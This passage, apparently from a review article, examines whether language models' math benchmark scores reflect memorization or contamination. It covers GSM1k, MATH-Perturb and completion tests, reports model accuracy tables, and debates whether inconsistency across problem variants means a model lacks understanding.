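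Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models are exceptions. Math-Shepherd has one of the largest accuracy drops, although it gives the test problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models give them a high probability, and their developers found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, but their accuracy hardly drops. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also fit a model to a benchmark indirectly, by collecting training data that resembles it or by releasing whichever version scores best on it. A model developed this way would do worse on new problems even if it recalled none of the benchmark's answers.

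They also argue that a model can reason even if its accuracy drops. Phi-2 lost 6 points, but it still solved half of the new problems.

GSM1k contains no second version of any problem, so it misses some kinds of failure that a test with variants can detect. A model whose method works for some numbers and fails for others would probably score about the same on GSM1k and GSM8K.

### Changes that keep the method and changes that break it

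For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. Twelve PhD students with a strong background in mathematics wrote two new versions of each problem. The original method still solves one version, usually made by changing numbers, but not the other. Both versions had to stay close to the original wording and have a new answer. A second person checked every answer, and the team reviewed all the problems where OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the answer key.

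| Model | Originals | Method kept | Method broken | Old answers among errors, method kept | Old answers among errors, method broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 0 of 14 | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 2 of 25 | 10 of 61 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 4 of 106 | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 6 of 116 | 13 of 171 |
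| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tuned | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 6 of 135 | 10 of 203 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 57.0 | 55.2 | 34.4 | 5 of 125 | 17 of 183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 13 of 191 | 18 of 251 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 13 of 258 | 14 of 263 |

GPT-4o lost 5 points of accuracy on variants that PhD students wrote and checked, which could be solved by the same method as the original problems. It lost 34 points on ReasonAgain's MATH variants, even though it found ReasonAgain's original problems easier. The most likely reasons for the larger drop are faulty variants and harder numbers, since GPT-4o generated ReasonAgain's variants and they were used without being checked.

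The last two columns give the count that is missing from ReasonAgain. Across all 18 models, the old answer made up 4.5 percent of the errors when the method stayed the same and 6.5 percent when it changed. Most errors have nothing to do with the change, because the models missed many of the originals too, so it is better to compare the number of old answers with the drop itself. GPT-4o solved 14 fewer problems after the change and gave the old answer 4 times, so recalled answers could account for up to about a third of its drop. They probably account for less, since Mathstral 7B gave the old answer 11 times while solving only one problem fewer, which suggests that many of these matches have other causes. Huang and colleagues read the responses that gave an old answer and found only one that repeated the model's response to the original word for word.

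The problems came from both the training split and the test split of MATH, which is the most useful part of the design. On changed problems that the original method could still solve, the 18 models lost an average of 4.2 points for the training split and 0.1 for the test split. If the changed problems were simply harder, accuracy should have dropped on both. GPT-4o fell from 68.9 to 61.0 percent on the training problems but only from 64.4 to 63.5 percent on the test problems. The extreme case is MetaMath-13B, whose developers generated its training questions from existing ones. It fell from 32.3 to 7.3 percent on the training problems and rose from 5.2 to 7.8 percent on the test problems.

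Familiarity with the original problems best explains this pattern. The pattern is not equally clear for every model, since GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost more accuracy on the test problems than on the training problems. The averages also come from only 164 and 115 problems, and the training-split figure shrinks to 3.0 points without MetaMath-13B.

Every model in the table did worse on the changed problems, where the original method no longer works, than on the originals. The drop alone doesn't show that the models recalled a method, because the new problems need more advanced mathematics and would be harder for anyone. Huang and colleagues therefore looked at the errors. In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three, chosen at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the changed version, the three present in a fixed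 order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Only one of the three can be in the middle, so the chance is a third as large, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that all three must sit together, used the original method and answered 1/12.

They estimate that errors of this kind make up 40 percent of o1-mini's mistakes and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on problems where the model had solved an easier version. These percentages come from 8 and 5 cases among the 20 errors inspected for each model, and another reader might count differently. Still, they show that recalled methods cause errors in strong models, and a test that keeps the method the same will not reveal this.

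### Questions completed from memory

Researchers can also test for memorization without altering a problem, by giving a model only the beginning and letting it continue. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the first few words, which include neither the 2 nor the 24, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly and then solved it correctly, answering 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question.

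Given the first 60 percent of each problem, the models reproduced the rest exactly in the following percentage of cases:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two collections on the right are newer than the Qwen2.5 models. Guessing can't reproduce the second half of a math problem word for word half the time, so this result is about as strong as evidence of contamination gets without access to the training data.

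Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct answer to 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, against 2 percent on LiveMathBench. This doesn't show that the model took the shortcut of remembering the answers. It could have restored the missing text from memory and then solved the complete problem, and Wu and colleagues report that its responses contained coherent steps.

Changing the numbers in a problem can help distinguish memorizing it from being able to solve it. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 7 points in MATH-Perturb when the problems changed but the solution method stayed the same, and only 6 of its 135 errors were answers to the original problems. If it has memorized as many questions as the untuned version, it can still solve most of them with other numbers. The untuned version looks worse because it lost 14 of its 37 points on AMC problems in VAR-MATH.

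When Wu and colleagues trained models with randomly assigned rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose but Llama's did not. On newly generated arithmetic expressions, which no model could have seen, only correct rewards produced steady progress. Wu and colleagues conclude that the random rewards led Qwen to retrieve answers it had memorized from contaminated training data. The comparison does not fully isolate contamination, because long arithmetic expressions differ from MATH problems in other ways too, and training on them gave partial credit for answers that were close.

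Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from formatting. The untuned Qwen models did much worse when the researchers put each question into the standard chat format, which they had never been trained on. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without that format.

### From inconsistent to "does not understand"

Yu and colleagues want to measure more than whether a model relies on shortcuts. They say the share of problems on which a model gets every variant right shows whether it truly understands the reasoning.

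There is a good argument for this. A method for solving Natalia's problem should work for any number of clips, not just 48. Someone who can find the total for 48 clips but not for 30 seems to lack such a method, however they got 72. GPT-4o's errors in ReasonAgain also tended to recur when it tried again, so we can't dismiss them all as momentary lapses.

People who know a method also make mistakes. A bookkeeper who gets one sum in fifty wrong still understands addition. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) shows how easily models and people can be held to different standards. It gave five models exponential growth problems from a psychological test, and their average accuracy fell from 86.8 to 53.1 percent when all three numbers in each problem changed. The paper argues that a person with mathematical understanding should not get much worse after such a change, but it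 attributes its human test-takers' errors mainly to exhaustion from so much calculating.

Few experiments have also given the changed problems to people. Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024), in *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?*, did so with 25 problems about counting combinations, each in five forms. In one problem, the task is to count the ways three girls can divide nine pearls, and the version with new numbers has 13 girls and 54 pearls. The participants were 35 Ukrainian students aged 13 to 18 who had taken part in mathematical competitions, and each saw only one form of any problem.

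| | Original form | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 78 | 70 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 82 | 67 |

(Scores are percentages. The students' scores cover the best five of the seven people in each group.)

The experiment is too small to show whether the changes affected the students, although the paper's abstract describes them as unaffected. The students lost 8 points, but each of their scores comes from 125 answers, so chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 11 points. GPT-4-Turbo lost nearly twice as much. The new numbers were usually larger, but both the students and the model could give a formula as their answer, so long calculations should have mattered less than they do in ReasonAgain. The students were also unusually well prepared. How ordinary people would do on ReasonAgain's variants is unknown, and without that comparison it is hard to say how consistently a solver must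 answer to count as understanding the problems.

Another reply is that reliability comes in degrees, while "understands" sounds like yes or no. If a model had to solve every variant of a problem to count as understanding it, then whether a model with a small error rate understood the problem would depend on how many variants someone chose to generate.

The same difficulty appears when a model attempts a single problem repeatedly. Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the changed problem about the presenters 20 times, and it answered correctly in half of the attempts. In 30 percent of the wrong attempts, it relied on the original problem. It would be odd to say either that the model understands the problem or that it doesn't.

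The claim that a model's reasoning is fragile holds up better, because it only requires a method that works on some versions of a problem and fails on others that need the same steps. It comes with a number, the share of versions on which the method fails, and people can agree on that number while disagreeing about understanding. (A model that writes the correct formula for every variant and only multiplies wrongly is not fragile in this sense.)

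### What a pass shows

If the variants have different answers, a model that solves them all has not just recalled the original answer. It may still have learned a template for that type of problem, which it uses without checking whether the template applies. For example, the formula for Eliza's pay that subtracts 40 from her hours is correct whenever she works overtime, so a model that always uses it will solve every overtime variant but get a 35-hour week wrong.

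The results for o1-mini look much like this. New numbers did not lower its score in MATH-Perturb, and a test like ReasonAgain would have shown no problem. But its score fell 16 points when the changes made the original method fail, and some of its errors came from using that method anyway.

Zhang and colleagues raise a related objection, that a test generated from code covers only a tiny part of the possible problems because its questions are the same few problems with different numbers. This also makes the test easy to train for. A generator like those Khan and colleagues extract can produce as many solved variants as a developer wants, and a model trained on them could learn a formula for each problem in the test.

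A single worked solution raises the scores considerably. Huang and colleagues placed the original problem and its solution before each changed problem. For comparison, they also tried a random problem from the same subject.

| Model | Changed problem | No example | Random example | Original as example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Method kept | 58.4 | 62.4 | 83.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Method broken | 38.7 | 40.9 | 49.5 |
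| GPT-4o | Method kept | 62.0 | 63.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4o | Method broken | 39.4 | 37.3 | 43.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better on the changed problems when given the original solutions than it did on the original problems without help. A model that learned the original solutions during training could gain in a similar way, and its accuracy on the changed problems would then be weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar types of problem.

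Whether relying on a practiced method is a fault depends on what the test is for. A student who has practiced fifty overtime problems has learned something about overtime pay, but may also use the method where it doesn't apply. When problems were changed so that the original method no longer worked, showing Claude 3.5 Sonnet the original solution as an example helped it solve 57 problems it had missed without the example, but it also missed 27 it had solved. Huang and colleagues attribute such losses to the misleading example. Some would probably have happened anyway, since the model's answers to these problems vary from one attempt to the next. A second run with no example would have shown how many.
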